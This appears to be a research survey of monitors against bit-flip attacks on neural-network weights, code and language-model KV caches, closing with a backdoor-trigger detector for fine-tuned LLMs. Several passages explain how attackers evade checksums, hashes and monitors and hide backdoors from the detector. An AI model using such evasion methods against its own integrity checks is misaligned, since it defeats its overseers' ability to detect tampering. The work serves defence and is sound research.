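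### Hashes on sensitive layers, codes on sensitive weights

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) estimates how vulnerable each layer is to bit flips and hashes only the k most vulnerable ones. The defender keeps one 8-bit hash per chosen layer in on-chip memory, which the paper assumes the attacker can't reach. While the network runs, the monitor recomputes the hashes and raises an alarm if one has changed. The user then reloads the model.

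The hash works through a layer's weights one byte at a time, using a table T that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in random order:

hₙ = T[hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ]

Here xₙ is the next weight and ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives a 1 in each bit position where two bytes differ. If a single weight changes, the hash changes at that point. T never maps two inputs to the same output, so the difference persists to the end and the check always detects it. If several weights change, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one, but only one of the 256 possible values for the later weight does so. An attacker who can't calculate that value escapes detection with probability 1/256 in each layer where two or more weights change.

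An attacker can't do this calculation because the defender keeps secret the order in which the weights enter the hash. An attacker who knew both the table and the order could compute which bits to flip in each later weight to restore the hash. The pattern of flips differs from weight to weight. Of the 255 possible patterns, 8 flip a single bit, so about 3% of weights would need only one flip. In a layer with thousands of weights, one extra flip would then usually be enough.

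Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG detected every attack with no false alarms, in some cases with only one hashed layer. It needed less than 1.3 KB of storage and added less than 1% to the running time on an embedded graphics processor. Their threat model allows the attacker to know which layers the monitor checks, but they tested HASHTAG against progressive bit search, which targets the most damaging bits without trying to avoid hashed layers. The 1/256 bound covers only flips inside hashed layers.

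An earlier design, *Concurrent Weight Encoding-based Detection for Bit-Flip Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020), picks sensitive weights from a few of the most sensitive layers and trains a single-layer perceptron, a very simple network, to turn them into a secret code. The monitor recomputes the code at run time and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who knows which weights it covers can change any of the others, in the same layers or elsewhere. The *NeuroPots* team, which includes two of the designers of weight encoding, later found that it detected fewer attacks than their own method and that its checks took roughly 90 to 100 times as long on AlexNet, an older image classifier.

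### Planted weak points

Liu, Yin and colleagues try to steer the attacker toward chosen weights rather than predict which weights it will target. They plant "honey neurons", designed so that progressive bit search is unusually likely to select their outgoing weights, and check only those weights.

The gradient for a weight is the activation that feeds into it multiplied by an error term from the layer above. The defender creates a honey neuron by multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor γ and dividing its outgoing weights by γ. The products stay the same apart from rounding, so the network behaves almost as before. But the gradients for those weights are now γ times as large, and so is the damage from a bit flip. With γ = 3, flipping the top bit of one of these weights is equivalent to changing an ordinary weight by 384 steps, while a flip can normally change a weight by at most 128.

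The defender picks the neurons at random, usually across ten layers, and keeps γ at 3 or below so that the neurons don't stand out. The defender also stores checksums for small blocks of honey weights in protected memory, along with a clean copy of the weights, so the monitor can repair them after an alarm.

In tests on six networks, with 50 runs per attack, the monitor detected every attack. For the standard bit-flip attack, it restored accuracy to within 3 percentage points of the original in about 90% of runs. The checks added 1.1% to 9.7% to the running time and 0.1% to 1.3% to storage. The planted neurons lowered accuracy by up to 1.9 points and made the networks easier to break. A realistic Rowhammer attack that flips at most one bit per memory page needed an average of 5 flips to ruin ResNet-20, compared with 16 without the planted neurons.

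Liu, Yin and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the scheme works but not where the honey neurons are. These attackers tried four methods:

- skipping the bits with the largest 2% of gradients
- skipping the most active 5% of neurons
- attacking only those neurons, on the theory that the defender had avoided them
- running the search 50 times and skipping neurons that kept attracting flips

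The monitor still detected every attack, though the share of successful repairs fell to between 75% and 82%.

An attacker who knows every location can avoid the honey weights. For this case, Liu, Yin and colleagues changed the design by turning whole sensitive layers into honey neurons and halving the activations of other vulnerable neurons, which makes flips there less harmful. On ResNet-20, the attacker then needed 82 to 243 flips, compared with 14 on the unprotected network, while honey weights made up only 1.8% to 2.4% of the total. But none of those flips sets off an alarm, so the defence works only if the attacker cannot make that many.

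### Checksums over every weight

RADAR checks all the quantised weights but keeps very little information about each. Li and colleagues divide each layer into groups of G weights, add up each group, and store two bits of the sum M as its signature:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. A flipped top bit changes the sum by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which always changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions leave the sum unchanged.

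In this example, a group contains four weights, 5, −20, 30 and 9. The attacker flips the top bit of the first weight and then of the second. The "masked" columns show the same sums when the monitor, following a secret key, reverses the sign of the second weight before adding.

| Weights in memory | Plain sum | S_A, S_B | Masked sum | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −20, 30, 9 | 24 | 0, 0 | 64 | 0, 0 |
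| −123, −20, 30, 9 | −104 | 1, 1 | −64 | 1, 1 |
| −123, 108, 30, 9 | 24 | 0, 0 | −192 | 1, 0 |

After both flips, two of the four weights are badly wrong, but the plain sum is back at 24, so the monitor raises no alarm. The masked sum does detect the attack.

Masking alone still misses some attacks, because the key gives half of all pairs the same sign, and opposite flips in those pairs cancel. RADAR's key is only 16 bits long. If it repeats along a group of 512 weights, weights 16 places apart always get the same sign, and an attacker who knows the grouping can pick pairs that are sure to cancel. RADAR therefore interleaves the weights, drawing each group from places spread across the layer, at a spacing that the defender can keep secret and vary between layers. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing can't tell which weights share a group. If a flip meant to cancel another lands in a different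 group, the first flip remains detectable and the second can trigger another alarm.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the 10 flips per attack. Since one detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, it should miss a whole attack far less often than it misses a single flip. In a simulated layer of 512 weights with ten random top-bit flips, all ten went undetected in about one in 100,000 trials when the weights were checked in groups of 32. After an alarm, RADAR sets every weight in the affected group to zero, which does limited harm because most weights are already close to zero. Zeroing the weights raised the attacked ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to about 61% with groups of 512, and to 66% with groups of 128.

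Li and colleagues then tested RADAR against an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the interleaving. On ResNet-20, this attacker made the usual 10 bit flips and added 10 more in the opposite direction to cancel their effect on the checksum. Without interleaving, detection fell sharply and the repair recovered much less accuracy. With interleaving, RADAR detected about the same share of flips as in an ordinary attack.

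The same attacker can also avoid flipping the top bits. Flipping the second-highest bit changes a weight by 64, which may leave the sum between the same two multiples of 128. In the example, changing the first weight from 5 to 69 raises the plain sum from 24 to 88, and both signature bits remain 0. The attacker needs more flips this way, about 30 instead of 10 for similar damage on ResNet-20. If the sums are spread evenly, the two-bit signature would still detect roughly half of these flips, so 30 scattered ones would almost certainly cause an alarm. The attack would weaken repair more than detection, because the monitor would leave many damaged groups in place.

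A third signature bit closes this gap:

S_C = ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2

Any single change of 64 alters S_C, which goes from 0 to 1 in the example. The longer signature takes 50% more storage, or about 8.4 KB instead of 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 with groups of 512. The attacker could respond by flipping the third-highest bit instead, which changes a weight by only 32 and so should require still more flips.

### Choosing layers by measured damage

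Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, return to protecting selected layers, but they measure sensitivity directly. They flip a small share of the bits in one layer at random, normally 2%, and record how far accuracy falls:

S_ℓ = A_clean − average accuracy with random flips in layer ℓ

They then sort the layers by this score and add them to the protected set, most sensitive first, stopping before the set exceeds a coverage target. For concentrated attacks on image classifiers, the target is 10% of the weights. For random memory errors, it is 20%, or 40% on ImageNet. In the networks they studied, the most sensitive layers tended to be early or narrow ones with few weights, so protecting them adds little overhead.

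SANAI repairs errors as well as detecting them. It applies an error-correcting code to the highest few bits of each protected weight. It hides the code's parity bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes do little harm, so the model takes up no more memory. A secret key determines how SANAI hides the parity bits and which weights share a block of the code. Without the key, the parity bits look like noise.

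Keyed grouping matters because only a fixed number of errors can be repaired in each block, four in the version for concentrated attacks. Rahaman and colleagues used progressive bit search to make 500 flips in a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18. When neighbouring weights shared a block, 22 blocks had more errors than could be repaired, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. With keyed grouping, the same flips put at most three errors in any block, and accuracy stayed at 94.9%.

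The same setup failed on ImageNet. SANAI repaired every block, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the 500 flips had also damaged weights in the unprotected 90%. This attacker had not tried to avoid the protected layers.

For attacks on language models, Rahaman and colleagues rank layers by the sum of |gradient × weight| over each layer. Ranking by weight size alone never selected the small attention projections, the matrices that help determine how each token draws on the others. The attacks target these matrices, so the model collapsed as if unprotected. The gradient-based score selected them even at 10% coverage.

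SANAI was also tested against an attacker who knows how the code works. On Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, an attacker who knew which weights shared a block needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to an undefended model, a 23-fold increase. When the key kept the grouping secret, SANAI repaired every error, even in the largest attack tested, which used 1,300. These results concern an attacker who tries to overload the code. The version used on language models is guaranteed to correct any number of flipped top bits, but that guarantee is also limited to protected layers.

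### What partial and complete coverage cost

Schemes that check only some weights usually do so for speed. The table compares them with three that check every quantised weight. One is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard checksum that Li and colleagues used as a baseline. Another is a small circuit that Rahaman and colleagues designed to check weights as they move from memory to the processor.

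| Scheme | Weights it checks | Extra storage | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASHTAG | most sensitive layers | under 1.3 KB | under 1% |
| NeuroPots | honey weights | 0.1% to 1.3% of the model | 1.1% to 9.7% |
| RADAR, ResNet-18 | all | 5.6 KB | 1.8% |
| RADAR, ResNet-20 | all | 8.2 KB | 5.3% |
| CRC, ResNet-18 | all | 36.4 KB | 9.7% |
| CRC, ResNet-20 | all | 28.7 KB | 27% |
| SANAI's checking circuit | all | none | none; 0.4% more chip area |

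The teams measured these overheads on different hardware, real and simulated, so small differences mean little. Even so, the case for checking only some weights looks weak. On ResNet-20, RADAR's check of every weight added 5.3%, while NeuroPots added 9.7% to check a small fraction of them. The processor already fetches every weight to run the network, so checking them at that step adds only a little arithmetic. SANAI's circuit detects any single flipped bit in a block of 16 weights and never stalls the processor. A conventional circuit using the same code would need 1.22 MB of separate parity storage for ResNet-18.

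Checking every weight can still be too slow if the check is a separate pass over the model or uses a stronger code, as the CRC figures show. Such checks also vary in strength. RADAR reads every weight but is designed around the top bits, so a patient attacker can change lower bits instead.

### Whether attackers need many more flips

Designers of partial schemes can argue that a monitor only needs to cover the most damaging weights, because an attacker limited to the rest may need more flips than the hardware allows. The 100 random flips that barely affected ResNet-18 support this, as does the rise from 14 flips to at least 82 in the NeuroPots test.

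Extra flips can be an obstacle for Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses rows of memory until bits in nearby rows flip. Only some memory cells can flip, and the attacker must place each chosen bit in one of them. Liu, Yin and colleagues assume a limit of one flip per 4 KB page. ResNet-20's weights fill only about 66 pages, so 82 flips would exceed that limit. The limit is much looser on larger models. Their strengthened ResNet-34 required 130 flips instead of 10, and its 22 MB of weights fill more than 5,000 pages. An earlier Rowhammer attack made 13 flips in 66 seconds, and at that rate 130 would take about 11 minutes.

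The flip counts are also unreliable. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-20 five times from different random starting points and attacked each copy five times. The average number of flips needed to reduce a copy to guessing ranged from 7 to 27, so a threefold increase in a single comparison could come from the training run alone. For VGG-11, another image classifier, the averages ranged from 43 to 113.

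This variation affects some of the largest published gains. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He et al. (2020) trained networks to tolerate bit flips, for instance by restricting weights to two values. They reported that attackers then needed 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. Hector and colleagues point out that two of the paper's experiments on the same undefended VGG-11 gave averages of 56.6 and 16.4 flips. The VGG-11 gain changes by a factor of more than three depending on which average is used as the baseline.

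Most attackers don't need to reduce a network to guessing. Hector and colleagues found that the last part of the decline in accuracy takes most of the flips. The VGG-11 copy that took 113 flips on average to reduce to guessing had already dropped to 25% accuracy after about 20. All these figures come from particular search methods, so they are only upper limits on the number of flips an attacker needs. On fully connected networks, a simple variation of the standard search did much better than the original.

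The strongest evidence against the argument comes from parameters outside the ranking. Quantised networks keep a few small sets of parameters at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. In image classifiers these are often 32-bit numbers, and flipping a high bit can change one enormously. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random bits in these parameters. On four image classifiers, their successful attacks needed a median of 2 to 4 flips, compared with 6 to 19 for progressive bit search on the quantised weights. Extra flips were supposed to make attacks harder mainly because the attacker had to hit exact bits, but almost any bit in these parameters works.

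Abumandour and colleagues note that most defences against bit flips protect only the weights, and that HASHTAG, NeuroPots and RADAR all focus on the targets of gradient-based searches. Extending a checksum to the high-precision parameters should add little overhead, since they make up less than 10% of the parameter bits in the image classifiers and less than 0.04% in the language models. Other attacks flip bits in the program code that runs the network, and the extended checksum would still miss those.

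## Faults outside the checked weights, and monitors that watch effects

A model's answers depend on its weights, the program code that does the arithmetic, and the memory that holds intermediate results. RADAR and HASHTAG don't check the code or that memory. Even when they cover every weight, they still watch only a fixed part of the system, so an attacker can get around them by damaging another part.

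### Flipped bits in a compiled model

Researchers usually run a network inside a framework such as PyTorch, which works through a description of the layers and calls a library routine for each. For phones, embedded devices and some cloud servers, engineers may instead compile the network into a standalone program. The program file stores the weights and the machine code in separate sections.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked the code section of compiled models. Flipping one bit there can send a layer's output to the wrong address or make the program skip part of a calculation. It can also shift a write by two bytes, so that later instructions read the misaligned data as enormous numbers. The weights don't change, so a hash of them stays the same.

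Rowhammer attacks on the code of nine compiled image classifiers, run five times each on real DDR4 memory, needed an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a classifier to guessing. A single flip was enough in 71% of the attacks, and no program crashed. Three earlier attacks on weights needed averages of 12.25 to 23.63 flips, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from the original papers and from other networks. Quantisation makes attacks on weights harder but gave little protection here, as quantised classifiers needed only 1.4 to 1.6 flips.

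The attacker doesn't need to know the weights either, because about half of the harmful bits in one program were also harmful at the same position in programs with the same architecture but different training data. Many architectures are public, so keeping the weights secret is a weak defence.

Harmful bits made up about 2% of the code and were spread fairly evenly through it, so protecting a few sensitive places is not enough. However, the code is small enough to check in full. In one compiled ResNet-50 classifier it takes up about 43 KB, while the weights take up tens of megabytes. Protecting the check is harder, because the check is itself code. If it is part of the same program, flipping one bit in its comparison routine can disable it. A weight checksum compiled into the program has the same weakness.

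### A check tied to the code it protects

The same research group later built BitShield, a defence designed to detect changes to both code and weights (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *BITSHIELD*). Before every layer, a small routine computes a checksum of the whole code section and deliberately crashes the program if the result is wrong. Because an attacker may disable these routines, BitShield adds a "semantic integrity guard", which monitors how the network reaches its answer.

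For each input, the guard compares the network's class probabilities y with u, a distribution that gives every class the same probability. It measures the difference D(u, y) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and computes the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights W:

g = ∂D(u, y) / ∂W

The statistic is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. The designer records its minimum, average and maximum on the training data (G_min, G_avg and G_max), and the guard accepts an input if

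G_min − e(G_avg − G_min) ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ G_max + e(G_max − G_avg)

where e, normally 0.3, leaves some room for unfamiliar inputs.

The guard also depends on the code being intact. Let V be numbers that the guard needs for its calculation, and c₀ the correct checksum of the code. BitShield stores V ⊕ c₀ instead of V. At run time it computes the current checksum c and tries to recover V:

(V ⊕ c₀) ⊕ c = V only if c = c₀

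If the code has changed, the guard calculates with the wrong numbers, and its result will probably fall outside the accepted range. The attacker can't bypass this by disabling a single checksum comparison, and the compiler spreads the masking operations across the layer's code.

Although the guard reads only the last layer, it can respond to faults anywhere upstream. Its statistic is coarse, however. For a dense last layer followed by softmax, the usual step that turns scores into probabilities, the gradient splits into two factors:

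‖g‖₁ = ‖h‖₁ · ‖y − u‖₁

where h holds the activations that enter the layer. With ten classes, the second factor is close to 1.8 for any confident answer, right or wrong. The guard therefore depends mainly on the size of h. Faults that make the activations very large or wipe them out should be easy to detect. A fault in the last layer's own weights leaves h unchanged, so if it replaces one confident answer with another, the statistic will hardly move.

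Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten combinations of network and dataset. The attackers knew the whole design and tried to lower accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or crashing the program. On unprotected programs, attacks on code always succeeded and attacks on weights succeeded 96.24% of the time. BitShield cut these rates to 0% and 7.48%. It stopped 97.51% of attacks on average across the three attackers, two of which targeted code. It added 2.47% to the running time on average and 8.22% in the worst case, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

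The attacker who targeted weights avoided the bits with the most influence on the guard. When this attacker was willing to skip up to 90% of the bits, the success rate rose to 15.29%. The 0% success rate for attacks on code also calls for caution, because the team simulated Rowhammer using published measurements of how many bits flip in 40 memory modules. In 47% of the code trials, the attacker found no usable bit that the simulated memory could flip and that would get past the defence. Memory with more flippable bits would give the attacker more options.

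### Faults in a language model's cache

BitShield's threat model leaves out attacks on activations. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a network overwrites its activations with every input, so an attacker would have to induce a new memory fault each time, which takes a lot of effort. This reasoning is less convincing for language models, which keep some activations for much longer.

A language model generates text one token at a time. For every earlier token, each attention layer needs two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To avoid recomputing them at every step, the model stores them in a key-value cache. If α_j is the attention that the current token gives to token j, an attention head computes

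output = Σ α_j v_j

where v_j is the value list for token j. An error δ in v_j therefore changes the output by α_j δ at every later step that attends to that token.

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, showed that flipping one bit in these values can control a classification. They fine-tuned five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to classify text from five datasets. For almost every model and target class, a single flip steered at least 99% of test inputs to the attacker's chosen class, and the lowest rate was 93.8%. The attacker did not need the victim's data, because locations chosen with 50 examples from a different dataset also worked on the victim's inputs. Without the flip, accuracy was unchanged.

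These tests emulated the flip in software. Al Nahian and colleagues also reproduced a bit flip on a graphics card with Rowhammer, but do not report success rates for running the complete attack on hardware.

A fault in the cache is temporary because the cached numbers belong to one request. The wrong value disappears when the server finishes the request and reuses the memory, so inspecting the model later reveals nothing unusual. A weight hash can't detect the fault even while it is active, because the weights never change. An operator also can't record a correct hash of the cache in advance, because its contents depend on what the user writes. A check has to take its reference value at runtime, after the model writes the numbers and before anything damages them, and CacheTrap doesn't propose one.

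### One damaged block, many requests

Some servers keep cached values after a request ends. If many users' requests begin with the same instructions, the server can compute the keys and values for that shared text once and reuse them. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, does this by default. Frequently reused blocks of cached values can stay in the cache indefinitely, so a fault in one can persist almost as long as a changed weight.

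In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped bits of cached numbers in software to study the effect on a model's output. Each cached number has 16 bits, and they ran 150 trials for every bit position on Qwen3-8B, an open model. Flips in 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the text coherent, though often changed. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". Flipping the top exponent bit, which changes a number's size enormously, usually turned the output into repetitive nonsense. The share of requests whose output changed ranged from 20% for the lowest bit to 92% for the top exponent bit.

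Only requests that used the damaged block produced different outputs. In 120 trials, requests with a different opening text produced exactly the same output as before. The share of altered answers stayed roughly constant over runs of 100 requests, because every request read the same wrong number.

The study counts any difference in wording as an altered answer, and most altered answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, so an altered answer isn't necessarily harmful. The study also flips bits at random locations, whereas CacheTrap searches for locations that produce a particular answer. The two studies therefore don't show how harmful a chosen fault in a shared block would be.

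Yamamoto and Matsuura propose hashing each block when the model finishes computing it, then hashing it again each time before a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the original text. Their version detected all 120 injected faults and raised no false alarms over 3,000 requests. The check had no measurable effect on speed, with the server generating 13.80 tokens per second with it and 13.69 without.

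The speed test handled one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On most servers, the two have separate memories, and the data would have to be copied between them. A block of 16 tokens takes up about 2.25 MiB, so checking a shared text of 1,000 tokens means copying and hashing about 140 MiB for every request. Hashing on the GPU would avoid most of that copying.

The check also misses flips that occur after the comparison but before the model reads the block, or before the server has recorded the first hash. It runs only when a request reuses a stored block, so it would not protect the values a request computes for itself, which CacheTrap targets. Yamamoto and Matsuura offered a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the threat plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can flip a bit in a chosen shared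 block on a running server.

### Eight readings from one inference

Extending integrity checks to code and cached values means checking more sites, each with its own way of recording a reference to compare against. An effect monitor instead looks for unusual behaviour, whatever caused it.

TERMon, which Sateesan and Dushku (2026) describe in *TERMon*, is a small hardware monitor for image classifiers on edge devices, such as sensors and satellites. For each image, it takes eight readings:

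- the average and spread of the pixel values
- the average activation and the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer
- the largest activation in the first dense layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread

For each class and reading, the designer records a normal range on clean images. TERMon looks up the ranges for the network's predicted class and flags the image if any reading falls outside its range. With a false-positive budget α divided equally among d readings, each range runs from the α/(2d) quantile to the 1 − α/(2d) quantile. For α = 1% and d = 8, that leaves 0.0625% of clean images beyond each end. TERMon checks the readings separately because a fault often affects only one or two of them, and a combined score could hide the change among normal readings.

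Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 32-bit weights. They made three sequences of random bit flips and examined the network at six points in each, from 1 to 500 flips, giving 18 cases. In eight cases, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and TERMon flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of images, about the same as its false-positive rate of 1.03% on the undamaged network. In the other ten, accuracy fell by 49.6 to 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of images, or 88.1% on average.

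The TERMon paper describes detection as proportional to the damage, but no 32-bit case had an accuracy loss between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the results don't show how well TERMon detects a loss of 5 or 10 points. The 18 cases also come from only three sequences, and all the flips were random. With 8-bit integer weights, which the bit-flip attacks on quantised networks target, random flips did too little damage to test detection.

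Because a damaged weight affects many images, TERMon can wait for repeated flags. It raises an alarm when at least two of the last three images are flagged. If each image is flagged independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any three images is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This probability is about 74% for the harmful case that was hardest to detect and about 0.03% for an undamaged network. In the hardest case, the chance of an alarm within twelve images is at least 99%. But with a camera that takes 30 images a second, an undamaged network would still trigger a false alarm every couple of minutes. Requiring four flags in six images reduces false alarms to one in about 9.2 million images, or roughly one every three and a half days, and the hardest case still triggers an alarm within twelve images 93.6% of the time. Successive video frames resemble each other, so their flags are unlikely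 to be independent, and real false alarms could be more frequent.

The monitor takes two clock cycles to reach a decision and uses about 7% of the logic on a small programmable chip. These figures exclude computing the eight readings, which the prototype does on a separate processor. Adding readings would not necessarily improve detection. In one comparison, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance caught 66.4% of images under heavy corruption with the eight readings, but only 1.3% with 128 average activations from the last convolutional layer.

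Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that TERMon protects against adversarial inputs. It flagged only 1.3% of successful fast-gradient-sign images and 16.1% of those from a stronger iterative attack, although neither attack was designed to evade it. Their threat model also excludes faults in activations or program flow. TERMon might detect damage from a flipped code bit or a wrong cached value, but they did not test this.

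### Statistics from every layer

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors more of the network. It adds counters to the chip that runs the network and collects statistics on each layer's activations. These include the mean, variance, entropy, share of near-zero values and kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are. Another statistic compares the current pattern of activations with a stored profile from the undamaged network. A classifier trained on clean and attacked networks uses these statistics to label the network as clean or attacked.

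After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the damaged layer. For each layer it averages how far the k statistics v_j have moved from their stored clean values:

shift = (1/k) Σ |v_j − v_j,clean| / (v_j,clean + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the layers that have shifted most, it finds weights far from the layer's usual range and resets them to the clean average. This repair raised a damaged ResNet-50 from 5.2% to 72.5% accuracy, close to its original 75.3%. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, accuracy rose only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack.

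BARE-AI's detection accuracy was 98% or more on some vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. It depended strongly on which bits changed. For 32-bit weights, accuracy was 95% to 98% for exponent flips. For flips in the mantissa (the 23 lowest bits), it was 70% to 75%, with false positives of 10% to 15%. Mantissa flips change a weight only slightly and usually do less harm.

Rahaman and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy for a single random bit flip, with 4.2% false alarms. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies for separate groups of bits, which suggest about 79% because mantissa bits make up 72% of a 32-bit weight. The two tests may have used different models or settings, but the lower figure is the safer guide to small changes.

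Detection accuracy was at least 93.8% against attackers who chose bit flips to keep the activation statistics normal. This is a more demanding test than TERMon's, though the result holds only for the search methods tested. The monitor adds less than 4% to chip area and less than 3% to energy use, and makes inference about 10% slower. With 20 counters, the slowdown is about 6% and accuracy is 93.6%. The overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more storage to correct more errors.

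No tested system achieved both the accuracy and the low overhead. The accuracy figures come from a group of three classifiers running in software with emulated counters. The overhead figures come from a design for a much smaller neural network meant to replace the three classifiers on the chip. BARE-AI also relies on the monitor itself being safe. The monitor's data take up only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect, but an attacker who controlled the trusted firmware could switch off the counters. BARE-AI has not yet been tested on ordinary inputs that change gradually.

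### Flagging changes or flagging harm

An integrity check and an effect monitor can give different results for the same fault. Suppose a fault in the small classifier with eight weights raises the weight connecting h₂ to score B from 1 to 3. A hash covers that weight, and a simple effect monitor raises an alarm if either class score exceeds 2.5.

| Input | h₁, h₂ | Scores A, B before | Scores A, B after | Answer after | Effect monitor | Hash |
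|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.4) | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 0 | A, correct | silent | alarm |
| (1.0, 0.8) | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.8 | B, wrong | silent | alarm |
| (0.8, 1.0) | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.6, 3.6 | B, correct | alarm | alarm |

The hash detects the change without running any input. On the first input, h₂ is zero, so the altered weight has no effect for the monitor to detect. On the second, the answer is wrong but the scores look ordinary. Only the third input sets off the alarm, although its answer is still correct. Because the fault persists, that alarm can protect later inputs, but it comes too late for the second input if that one arrives first. If a cache fault lasts for only one request, the monitor may have no later input on which to detect it.

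Rare effects are especially hard to detect. Suppose a fault that responds only to a trigger affects one input in 1,000, and a monitor flags 90% of the affected inputs. If the monitor has TERMon's false-positive rate of 1.03%, the fault would raise the share of flagged inputs only to about 1.12%. An operator would need tens of thousands of inputs to distinguish that increase from chance. A hash that covered the changed weight would detect the change at the next check.

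But a hash also raises an alarm for harmless changes. The 100 random flips that barely affected a quantised ResNet-18 would each count as a violation. Sateesan and Dushku argue that this matters on a satellite or remote sensor, where reloading a model can take a lot of resources. On an ordinary server, reloading takes few resources. Even a harmless flip there may mean someone is attacking the memory, so it is better to repair the weights before another flip does real damage.

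Hashes are a good choice wherever a correct copy exists and is easy to restore, which is usually true of both weights and program code. Effect monitors are more useful for faults in places that no hash covers, because they can detect damage where the designers never thought to check. They are a poor replacement for a hash because they raise false alarms, and an attacker can try to keep their readings normal.

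## Which fine-tuned weights to search for a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by design, so an auditor can't use a hash of the original weights to check whether the changes are harmless. If the original model is public, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. This leaves millions of small differences, most of them from ordinary training, so the auditor has to decide which ones to search for a backdoor.

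Khilar tests the choice of which weights to search, using a method meant to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar built the method, attacked it, changed how it picks layers, and attacked it again.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities, and each question includes an answer suggested by the user. A clean model gives the correct answer whatever the user suggests. A backdoored model does the same unless the question begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user.

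To react to a phrase, a model has to treat the phrase's tokens differently from others. Khilar therefore examines the matrices that take in a token's representation, the list of numbers that stands for the token at a given layer. Each layer has two groups of these matrices, one in its attention part and one in its MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Each group is one site. If ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted clean fine-tune, and x_ℓ(k) is the representation of token k at layer ℓ, the raw score is

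σ_ℓ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_ℓ(k)‖ over the site's matrices

This measures how differently the two models respond to that token at that site. The representations come from the base model, which the auditor trusts, and are averages over five neutral sentence openings.

Raw scores are a poor guide because some tokens score high after almost any fine-tuning. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history:

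z_ℓ(k) = (σ_ℓ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token has a raw score of 0.50 but usually scores 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Its z is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of only 0.05 but usually scores 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its z is 4, so it ranks higher. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

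The method then takes each token's highest z over ten sites in the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8, skipping the odd-numbered layers to save time. Its answer is the top-ranked token that consists of three or more letters. Khilar counts this as a success only if the token belongs to the trigger phrase. The training data also contain decoy phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers, so detecting that some odd phrase mattered is not enough.

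### Attackers who train other layers

The method identified a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then tested it against attackers who avoid or disguise the layers it reads.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained every layer | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0 to 5 untrained | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
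| Left layers 0 to 5 untrained, then filled them with noise or with changes from a clean model | 6 of 8 with each filler |
| Left layers 0 to 12 untrained | 4 of 8 |
| Left layers 0 to 12 untrained, then filled them | 0 of 16 |
| Trained against the score itself | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

Leaving layers 0 to 5 untrained moved the trace but did not remove it. The trigger ranked in the thousands at layers 0 to 4 but first at layers 6 and 8, which are inside the window of layers 0 to 8. This is weaker evidence for the window than it looks, because Khilar chose it knowing that this attack leaves a trace at layers 6 and 8. The attacks on layers 0 to 5 also failed to hide the trigger in largely the same models. Every miss came from one trigger, "Pelican dossier", in two training runs, so those rows are closer to one result than to several.

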